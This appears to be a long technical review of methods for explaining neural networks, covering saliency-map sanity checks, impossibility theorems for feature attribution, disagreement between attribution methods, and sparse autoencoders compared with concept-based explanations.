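Some researchers think good standards will emerge as people build more methods, just as deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that rising accuracy on shared benchmarks gave deep learning clear evidence of progress, and that explanation methods have nothing comparable. The conflicting proxy scores for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad support their argument.

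### What would settle the matter

None of these experiments tested the same methods at all three levels on one network. The retinal classifier would be a good candidate. Researchers could plant a fault, such as a camera mark that appears mostly on photographs of severe cases, and produce several kinds of explanation for the faulty network and a sound one. They would compute ROAR and similar scores, have lay people predict the network's grades, and have eye doctors decide whether to trust each network without being told about the mark. Control groups would see the network's confidence, a colleague's notes or nothing extra.

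Sparse autoencoders should be among the methods compared. Nanda's results suggest that they are most useful when nobody knows what to look for, the situation in which the explanations in the 2022 study failed. The comparison could also include conversation with a model that can describe the classifier's behavior, since the doctors' decisions would provide a common measure for all the methods.

Testing one fault would not be enough. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls for a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models, which would let researchers repeat the experiment many times. If the automated scores ranked the methods in the same order as the doctors' results, researchers could mostly rely on them. If the rankings differed, the scores would be a poor basis for choosing a method, and the field would need many more studies with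 people.

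## Can a saliency map show what a model has learned?

Before running a slow, expensive trial with eye doctors, researchers can check whether a saliency map fails a much cheaper test. If the map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone erases that learning. Adebayo and colleagues built two experiments on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They were concerned that researchers often preferred the methods that produced the most appealing pictures.

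### Scrambling the weights

The model parameter randomization test compares a trained network's saliency maps with its maps after researchers replace some or all of its weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. In cascading randomization, they randomized the layers one after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, until no trained weights were left. In independent randomization, they randomized a single layer and kept the trained weights in all the others. They used the classifier Inception v3, which they randomized in 17 stages, and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

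They measured the similarity between the maps from before and after in four ways, because no single formula captures what looks alike to a person:

- Signed rank correlation. This orders the pixels of each map from the most negative score to the most positive and compares the two orders. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones.
- Unsigned rank correlation. This does the same with the signs removed, so strong evidence against the answer counts the same as strong evidence for it.
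- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.
- A correlation between the directions of the edges in the two pictures.

As a check, they also compared real maps with random noise, and all four measures came out close to zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized. The paper's appendix includes an example with a network that estimates children's ages from x-rays of their bones. The guided backpropagation map for the trained network is virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with entirely random weights, so a doctor who relied on it would learn nothing about why the network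 chose an age.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photo of a junco, a small songbird, the bird was still recognizable after several stages of scrambling. The unsigned rank correlation and the two picture measures also stayed substantial, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### Scrambling the labels

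For the data randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digits and clothes, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and left the training procedure unchanged. They trained networks on the shuffled labels to more than 95% training accuracy. The networks could only reach that accuracy by memorizing, and they did no better than guessing on new pictures. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

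The comparison matters in fields like medicine. If the explanations for a set of CT scans stay the same after someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses, those explanations don't depend on the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. The guided backpropagation map changed too, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so an observer could easily accept it as a sensible explanation. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the digit's shape was still obvious.

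### Why the input shows through

Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply a factor that depends on the network by one that depends only on the picture, so scrambling the network leaves the second factor unchanged. Suppose an image has eight pixels, four black (0) and four white (1). The table gives the gradients at the white pixels for a trained network and a scrambled one. It omits the black pixels because multiplying their gradients by 0 always gives 0.

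| | Four black pixels | White pixel 1 | White pixel 2 | White pixel 3 | White pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, trained network | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Score, scrambled network | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The two sets of gradients are unrelated, and the signed rank correlation between the maps is exactly 0. The unsigned rank correlation is 0.78, because both maps rank the white pixels first and the black ones last. A heat map without signs therefore shows the white shape both times. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect when they multiplied real images by random vectors, and it was strongest for images with large empty areas, such as MNIST digits.

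In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues at Facebook AI measured how much of the similarity comes from the multiplication. They computed integrated gradients for an Inception network with and without the factor $x_i - x'_i$. Without it, the maps looked random from about the third stage of scrambling, and their SSIM was almost half that of the full method. Without the factor, however, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

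Text gave a different result. The team trained BERT, a language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative. After scrambling, the explanations from both versions of integrated gradients no longer resembled the originals. A token's score is a sum over all the numbers in its embedding, a step with no equivalent for images. The positive and negative parts tend to cancel, so no outline of the input remains.

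*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) recounts a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients. They found in 2018 that the method passes the sanity check if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores, which agrees with what Adebayo and colleagues measured. The dispute is about whether the explanation is the signed scores or the unsigned heat map. A program that reads the signed scores gets information about the network, while a person looking at the heat map mostly sees the photo.

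### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without any network or training data, so it would fail both tests. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for the same photos, and it closely resembled the maps from guided backpropagation. The detector's outlines often fall on the labeled object, so someone who already believes the network recognized it can take them as confirmation.

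Why might a saliency method behave like an edge detector? Adebayo and colleagues worked through a network with one layer and one filter, a 3 by 3 grid of weights $w_{km}$ that slides over a gray image. The output is the sum of all the units' activations. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is then

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{output}}{\partial x_{i,j}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

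where $a$ is 1 for a unit that is active and 0 for one that is not. In an evenly gray area, the nine units around a pixel are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Near an edge some are active and some are not, and the gradient takes a different value. The edges therefore stand out even if the weights are random. The researchers suggested that a similar principle might hold for many stacked layers, but they didn't prove it.

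"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" acknowledges that a map that doesn't depend on a network's weights may still reveal something about its architecture, which shapes what even an untrained network responds to. But such a map can't help anyone find a fault in what a particular network learned.

### A change that the network cancels

The tests above change the network and check whether the map changes too. In an earlier paper, *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker, Adebayo, Kim and others at Google Brain found a different problem. They kept the network's predictions the same and tested whether the map stayed the same too, a requirement they called input invariance.

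They changed how the pixels are stored. One network received MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Another received the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0. Each unit in the first layer adds a constant $b$, its bias, to its weighted sum. If every input shifts by $m$, subtracting $w \cdot m$ from the bias cancels the shift exactly:

$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

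Shifting the input and adjusting the bias to compensate leaves every later activation and prediction the same. For example, a unit with a weight of 2, a bias of 0 and an input of 0.5 outputs 1. Shifting the input to −0.5 and raising the bias to 2 leaves the output at 1 and the gradient at 2, but changes gradient times input from 1 to −1.

In the experiment, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients gave different maps with an all-zero baseline and identical maps with a black baseline, because black was 0 in one version of the data and −1 in the other, so the baseline shifted with the data. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

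Kindermans and colleagues then added the same checkerboard, instead of a single number, to every digit image. The checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps, even with the black baseline. They also chose a hand-drawn cat as the map they wanted and computed the shift that would make gradient times input produce it.

For integrated gradients, this is mostly the baseline problem again. A baseline left at zero stands for black in one version of the data and white in the other, so the two maps compare the image with different references. If the user shifts the baseline by the same amount as the data, the attributions don't change, because $(x+m)-(x'+m) = x-x'$. The result is more serious for gradient times input, which has no baseline to adjust. It also matters in practice for anyone who explains a network without knowing how its inputs were prepared.

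Guided backpropagation passes this test and fails the one with random weights. Neither test can therefore stand in for the other.

### Does the verdict depend on the task?

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. Their saliency maps could therefore look alike even if the saliency method is sound.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this objection in the language of causal inference. The task determines which pictures the researchers use and also what the trained network looks for, so it can distort a comparison between trained and random networks. They proposed comparing across several tasks instead:

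$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map for picture $x$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability of task $t$ given the picture. Adebayo and colleagues had used only the tasks that come with the standard datasets.

Yona and Greenfeld invented tasks in which a trained network has to look somewhere a random one wouldn't:

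- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say which digits were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two ImageNet photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group. It reached about 77%.

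In the last task, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photos for a random one. The maps also changed on the digit tasks. Guided backpropagation therefore passes the test on these tasks, and the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation isn't simply an edge detector. It doesn't show that the method works for the x-rays of children's bones, where the trained and random networks did give the same map, and someone explaining a real network can't swap its task for a more convenient one. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the two methods from example pictures and reported no similarity scores, although the pictures are easier to trust here because the two researchers designed the tasks and knew the right answers.

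The result of the weight test depends on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on three networks that find objects in photos and draw boxes around them. They inspected maps for 15 detections and scored how clearly scrambling the weights changed each method's maps. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, all scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of integrated gradients scored 5, but both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1.

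The scoring was subjective, but guided backpropagation's pass on EfficientDet-D0 has a clear explanation. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in how it handles ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are identical on that network.

### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues object to a different use of the randomization test. People had begun to rank saliency methods by how much their maps change, and to discard those that change least. Binder and colleagues compared this ranking with an occlusion test on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photos. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photo with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction dropped. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did substantially better on the occlusion test than the plain gradient, gradient times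 input and integrated gradients, but worse in the randomization ranking.

They trace part of the gap to SSIM, which multiplies two fractions for each pair of patches. One fraction compares the average values of the patches. The other compares their patterns:

$$\frac{\varepsilon + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two patches, $\mathrm{cov}$ is their covariance, $\mathrm{var}$ is the variance within a patch, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero, so this fraction and SSIM are both close to zero. A method that returned fresh random pixels every time would get close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of the plain gradient's success in this test may come from that resemblance rather than from sensitivity to what the network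 learned.

The rest of the gap arises because cascading randomization leaves the lower layers intact at first. Those layers still don't respond to some pixels, so the random layers above them can't either. When Binder and colleagues randomized everything above layer 12 of the classifier VGG-16, the LRP maps still showed a lake surface and an area of grass as irrelevant and a fish's outline as relevant.

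They also proved that large activations tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of activations is at least $K$ times as large as another, and random weights connect both to a unit in the next layer. If the groups have the same number of activations and $K = 10$, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's activations past the next few layers unchanged, scrambling one layer may hardly affect the output, in which case a faithful explanation should hardly change either.

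These arguments are convincing against using the test to rank methods, although several members of the team invented LRP and have an interest in its reputation. They are weaker as a defense of guided backpropagation, because both depend on layers that still work, and the x-ray example used a network with no trained weights left. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether there is any such effect, not to choose between two methods that both show one.

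Kim, with Hewitt and colleagues, later pointed out that when people or formulas can't distinguish the maps of trained and untrained networks, either the maps are the same or the measures can't describe the network's concepts. Integrated gradients offers some support for the second explanation, since the signed correlation immediately picked up a change that the unsigned measures missed. That explanation is much less plausible for the x-rays, because the two pictures are nearly identical and leave little room for hidden information. A difference that no reader can see wouldn't help the reader anyway.

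### The same test for sparse autoencoders

Circuit-style researchers face a similar problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They often judge SAEs with automated interpretability scoring, in which a language model describes what activates an internal feature, then predicts from that description alone where the feature is active in new text.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomization idea to this score in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. The scores were very similar in the larger models, but the random copies did noticeably worse in the smallest. As a control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so that nothing in the model consistently stood for any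 word. The score then fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring can detect a failure.

Random copies did well because their internal features were simple. Many were active on only one token or a few, and a description like "this is active on the word *river*" would be easy to write and check. In the trained models, but not in the random copies, the internal features of later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract meanings. Single-word detectors seem similar to edges in photos, since they reflect the input and need no learning. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove SAEs have learned something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

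Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3. In a third version, "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

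At least one of these baselines came close to a fully trained SAE on every standard measure. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72.

The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and the trained SAEs outperformed them, explaining 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 58% for a frozen decoder and 60% for a frozen encoder. Only about 30% of the internal features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

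The paper's strongest result is on artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%. The team presents this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

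### What passing proves

A method that fails on a given network and task can't help debug that network, because its map would have been the same if the network had learned nothing. The test takes little computation and no human participants, but its result applies only to the network, the task and the way of drawing the map that the researchers tested.

Passing the tests by Adebayo and colleagues shows only that a map depends in some way on the weights or the training labels. Random noise that changes with the weights would pass. SmoothGrad passes, but in the later study with hand x-rays it highlighted a hospital tag even when the network didn't rely on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues meant the tests as a first check before use, and nothing in the replies suggests that passing is evidence that a map is right.

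To test whether a saliency map shows what a model has learned, researchers need a network when they already know what it bases its predictions on, as with the espresso and the baboon or the captioned cabs in the TCAV paper. They can then check whether the map changes to highlight the correct place, not only whether it changes.

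## Do axioms make an attribution useful?

A saliency map can pass the randomization tests and still mislead its reader. Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms instead of such experiments to choose a method. Wang and colleagues explain that axioms appealed to researchers because they narrow the choice of possible explanations. The zebra photo has 150,528 unknown scores and only one output to explain, so infinitely many sets of scores would add up correctly. But Wang and colleagues warn that axioms may not be enough to make an explanation useful.

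Bilodeau, Jaques, Been Kim and colleagues proved a much stronger version of this warning in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024). They showed that a method can satisfy completeness and linearity and still do no better than guessing on questions people commonly want answered.

### Turning a question into a test

Bilodeau and colleagues start from what the user wants to find out, because understanding a model is "not well defined without a concrete downstream task". For example, a loan applicant may want to know how income affects the predicted chance of default, while an engineer may want to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

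They treat such a question as a hypothesis test with two possible answers. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications, and an applicant asks whether the score would rise or fall if she saved a little more. She sees the attribution scores $\phi$ for her application and uses some rule to answer. Let $r(\phi)$ be the probability that the rule gives the answer "rises". Its quality depends on two numbers:

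$$\text{sensitivity} = \min_{F \text{ rises}} r(\phi_F), \qquad \text{specificity} = \min_{F \text{ falls}} \big[1 - r(\phi_F)\big]$$

Each minimum is over all the models $F$ for which that answer is correct, so it measures how well the rule does on the hardest model. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 for anyone who guesses this way, whatever the percentage, so a useful rule has to total more than 1.

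According to the theorem, no rule can do so when the attribution method is complete and linear and the class of possible models is moderately rich. Integrated gradients and SHAP (a popular family of methods for computing Shapley values) meet the first condition, and neural networks easily meet the second.

### One score, two opposite answers

A model with one input illustrates the idea behind the proof. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The function $f(x) = x$ rises steadily. The function $g$ falls from 0 at the baseline to −1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then rises with slope 1 to reach −1 at the input. The table also includes $-g$.

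| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Slope at the input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $g$ | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| $-g$ | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

When a model has only one feature, a complete method attributes the whole change in the output to that feature, so every complete method produces the scores in the last column. If $x$ is the applicant's savings, saving more would help her equally under $f$ and $g$, but her savings get a positive score under $f$ and a negative one under $g$.

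No rule can fix this. The functions $f$ and $-g$ both give a score of 1, so any rule must treat them alike. If it answers "rises" with probability $r(1)$, it is right about $f$ with probability $r(1)$ and about $-g$ with probability $1 - r(1)$. Sensitivity and specificity can't exceed these two probabilities, respectively, so they add up to at most 1.

Linearity extends the argument to many features. For $F(x_1, x_2) = g(x_1) - g(x_2)$ with both inputs at 1, integrated gradients and SHAP score each part separately, which gives −1 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ would increase the output and raising $x_2$ would decrease it, so both scores have the wrong sign. They still add up to 0, the change in $F$ from the baseline.

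In general, however a model behaves near the input, one can change its behavior somewhere between there and the baseline to produce any chosen scores. Two hidden units can be enough, as in the network $g(x) = -3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ for inputs from 0 to 1.

The same construction makes the search for a watermark fail. A function that falls to −0.5 halfway and climbs back to 0 at the input gets a score of 0, although its slope at the input is 1.

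### Trained networks and direct queries

A theorem about the hardest model in a class doesn't show how trained networks usually behave. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments and reported that the impossibility result applies to neural networks on real data. These experiments can't establish how often attributions fail in general, but they suggest that the problem isn't limited to deliberately constructed functions like $g$.

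They advise defining the task first and then querying the model directly. For the loan applicant, that means making many copies of her application with different amounts of savings, running the model on each, and checking how its output changes. They proved that this brute-force approach can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows how many queries a simple version of the task needs. To estimate the share of changes that would raise the output to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to sample

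$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

changes at random. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, $n$ is about 18,400. A loan model that takes a thousandth of a second per application would need less than 20 seconds.

Querying the model directly takes a lot of computation when there is no specific question to answer. Integrated gradients scores every pixel of the zebra photo in one run, while making 18,400 queries about each of the photo's numbers would take about 2.8 billion evaluations. The altered inputs also have to be realistic, because an applicant has little use for an answer about applications that nobody would submit.

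### Why the methods disagree

People who use several attribution methods often get conflicting explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often run into such conflicts. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

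Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. On records of criminal defendants with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top words. On images, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so they ordered the pixels in essentially unrelated ways.

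Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a good explanation. They proved that eight popular methods all do the same thing, which is to fit a simple linear model to the network around the input. The methods differ in which altered copies of the input they fit, and in how they measure the error. The four gradient methods use these copies (with a baseline of zero):

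| Method | Copies of the input |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The input with a vanishingly small amount of random noise |
| SmoothGrad | The input with random noise |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled by a factor very close to 1 |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by random factors between 0 and 1 |

This fits what Krishna and colleagues found on the defendants' records. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients. But SmoothGrad, which adds noise, strongly disagreed with the two methods that scale by the input.

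On the function $g$, the plain gradient is 1 and integrated gradients gives −1. Both calculations are correct, but the first gives the slope at the input and the second gives the average slope along the path from the baseline to the input.

Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. If a linear explanation fits a network well in one neighborhood, there is always another neighborhood where its error is at least as large as the gap between the network and the best linear model. That gap is zero only if the network is itself linear. They recommend choosing methods that would recover the network exactly if it were linear.

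Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that asking which of two methods is correct is usually "ill-posed", because each method's assumptions determine which question it answers. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the baseline, the path and other choices along with the heat map, which would help researchers compare studies. But the loan applicant already has a question, and one of the methods gives the wrong answer to it.

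Few people choose on such grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners. In 86% of responses, participants either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they did not know how to choose. They often preferred KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. But agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients and SHAP agree perfectly on $g$, and both would mislead the applicant. Such training may still help if it makes the model simpler, because the methods can differ less on simple models.

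### Stability has limits too

Several other results show that attributions can't have every property people want. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, in general, no single attribution method can be robust and always give useful recourse. Robust means that small changes in the input never cause large changes in the scores, and recourse is advice on what to change to get a different decision.

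A model that accepts values below 40 or above 60 illustrates the conflict. Someone at 45 should lower their value and someone at 55 should raise it, so the score has to be negative for the first and positive for the second. If the score changes smoothly, it must be 0 somewhere in between, where it doesn't indicate a direction even though moving either way could lead to acceptance. Fokkema and colleagues suggest allowing several attributions at once, so that a person at 50 could see both options.

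Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study how feature rankings change when a model is retrained. If two features are closely correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, one version of the model may rely more on the first and another on the second. A ranking faithful to each version has to change between them, so it can't also be stable unless it ranks the two features equally. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models.

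This work comes from three independent researchers, but software has checked the proof, and the core argument is four lines long. It exposes a different problem from the one in $g$. Each ranking may describe its own model correctly, but it is a mistake to treat it as a fact about the borrowers. Caraker and colleagues wrongly write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist. Integrated gradients has both, and the theorem concerns what people can infer from methods that have them.

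*Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found the same kind of instability. Attribution maps from networks trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks performed well. The study cites the axiom of implementation invariance as a reason to expect closer agreement, but that axiom covers only networks that give identical outputs for every possible input. Networks that score similarly on a test can still differ on many inputs.

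Some instability comes from estimating the scores with random samples, and researchers can reduce it. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* offers tests of whether the features ranked highest belong there. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its variant of integrated gradients is about 90 times as stable in the worst case as the next-best method. Neither improvement makes the scores an answer to the applicant's question, since even a method that gave every pixel the same score for every photo would be perfectly stable.

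### The questions that completeness fits

Completeness is the right requirement when the question is about the difference from the baseline. If someone asks why the output of $g$ is lower at 1 than at 0, a score of −1 is correct, and the slope at the input is irrelevant. A chemist who wants to divide a molecule's predicted activity among its atoms is asking this kind of question. Even then, completeness fixes only the total, and the division can still depend on the method, as the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ showed.

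The same distinction applies to the flat function that Sundararajan and colleagues used against the plain gradient, which is 0 there while integrated gradients gives 1. Both values are right, because the gradient measures what a small change would do and integrated gradients explains how the output got so high.

Other people want to learn about the world rather than the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that SHAP, integrated gradients and several other methods assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the target the model predicts. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and another records only the noise. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. For readings of 5 and 2 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives 5 and −2. The −2 correctly shows that the model uses the second sensor,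 but a scientist would be wrong to conclude that the second reading alone gives any information about the signal.

### Ruling out awkward models

The impossibility theorem also no longer applies if the user knows enough about the model to rule out functions like $g$. Suppose the bank guarantees that the slope of its one-feature model varies by at most 0.5 between the baseline and the input. A score of 1 then means the average slope is 1, so the slope at the input must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The applicant can conclude that saving a little more would help.

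Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, develop this idea for tabular data. They compare the set of models that fit a known prediction with the set that also fits the explanation. An explanation is informative if the second set is less complex, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. This definition reflects the idea that an explanation should substantially narrow the set of possible models, though a stricter or looser definition might give different results.

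By this standard, a gradient is informative if the user knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small, but not if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function can have the given slope at one point and do almost anything elsewhere. The plain gradient gives the right slope for $g$, but without further knowledge of the model, the user can't tell from it what would happen if the applicant doubled her savings. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general.

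Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how smooth or simple a model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Both require information that a heat map doesn't contain. A useful guarantee may also be hard to prove for a large network, and a very loose one would rule out almost nothing.

A critic could fairly object that a trained network is not an arbitrary function. Training may favor smooth functions, in which case integrated gradients would often get the direction right. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues weaken this objection but don't refute it, because they don't show how often the method fails on the networks that hospitals and banks use.

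### How often do real networks behave like this?

The theorem is proved, but researchers still need to measure how often trained networks behave like $g$. They could take networks already in use and write yes/no questions in advance, such as whether a higher value on one lab test would raise a patient's predicted risk. About 18,400 direct queries per question would give a reliable answer. They could then calculate the sensitivity and specificity of integrated gradients and SHAP, averaged over networks and patients rather than in the worst case.

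A fair comparison would also give each approach the same amount of computation. By the formula above, 300 direct queries are enough to estimate, to within about 8 percentage points, the share of changes that raise the output. If the attribution scores did worse than that on a single question, there would be no reason to use them to answer it.

Attributions might still be worth computing when there are thousands of features and nobody knows which to ask about. One run of integrated gradients would rank them all, and researchers could then check the top ones with direct queries. They would also need to check a random sample of low-ranked features, because a feature like the watermark, with a score of 0, would never rank near the top.

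## Should people choose the concepts, or should they be found in the network?

TCAV misses any concept that nobody thinks to test, such as the jerseys in the basketball photos. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need people to suggest concepts, but it can return internal features that nobody can name and leave out the one that matters. In 2025 several teams compared the two approaches on practical tasks in language models, using linear probes to detect the concepts that people had chosen.

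### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Let $a$ be the activation vector at one layer for one token. The encoder turns $a$ into a list $z$ with one number per internal feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild $a$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d z + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in activation space, and $z_i$ is how much of direction $i$ goes into the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimize

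$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active internal feature, so most features are inactive for any one token. A larger $\lambda$ makes the description of each activation vector shorter but less accurate.

Suppose a layer has two units and the activation vector is (4, 3). With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE uses activations of 4 and 3, and the sparsity penalty is $7\lambda$. With the single direction (0.8, 0.6), it uses one activation of 5, and the penalty is $5\lambda$. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favors the single direction if this pattern is common. If (1, 0) stood for "red" and (0, 1) for "triangle", the SAE would learn a feature for "red triangle".

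As a side effect, the penalty above also discourages large activations. Many newer SAEs penalize only the number of active internal features, a quantity called L0. One such design, JumpReLU, sets every activation below a threshold to zero. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, described JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 internal features for a single layer of the language model Gemma 2.

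Training so many SAEs takes far more computation than making a CAV from 30 photos, so the team publishes the ones it trains. *Gemma Scope* (2024) covered Gemma 2, and other researchers have used it to study hallucination and to find secrets a model had learned. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs for every layer, and transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

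### The same concept from different photos

Two reasonable sets of photos for one concept can give very different CAVs. Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim (not Been Kim) and colleagues at Princeton tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022). They made CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene-classification network twice, once from each of two labeled image collections. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two versions was only about 0.08, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For "rock", the similarity was very slightly below 0.

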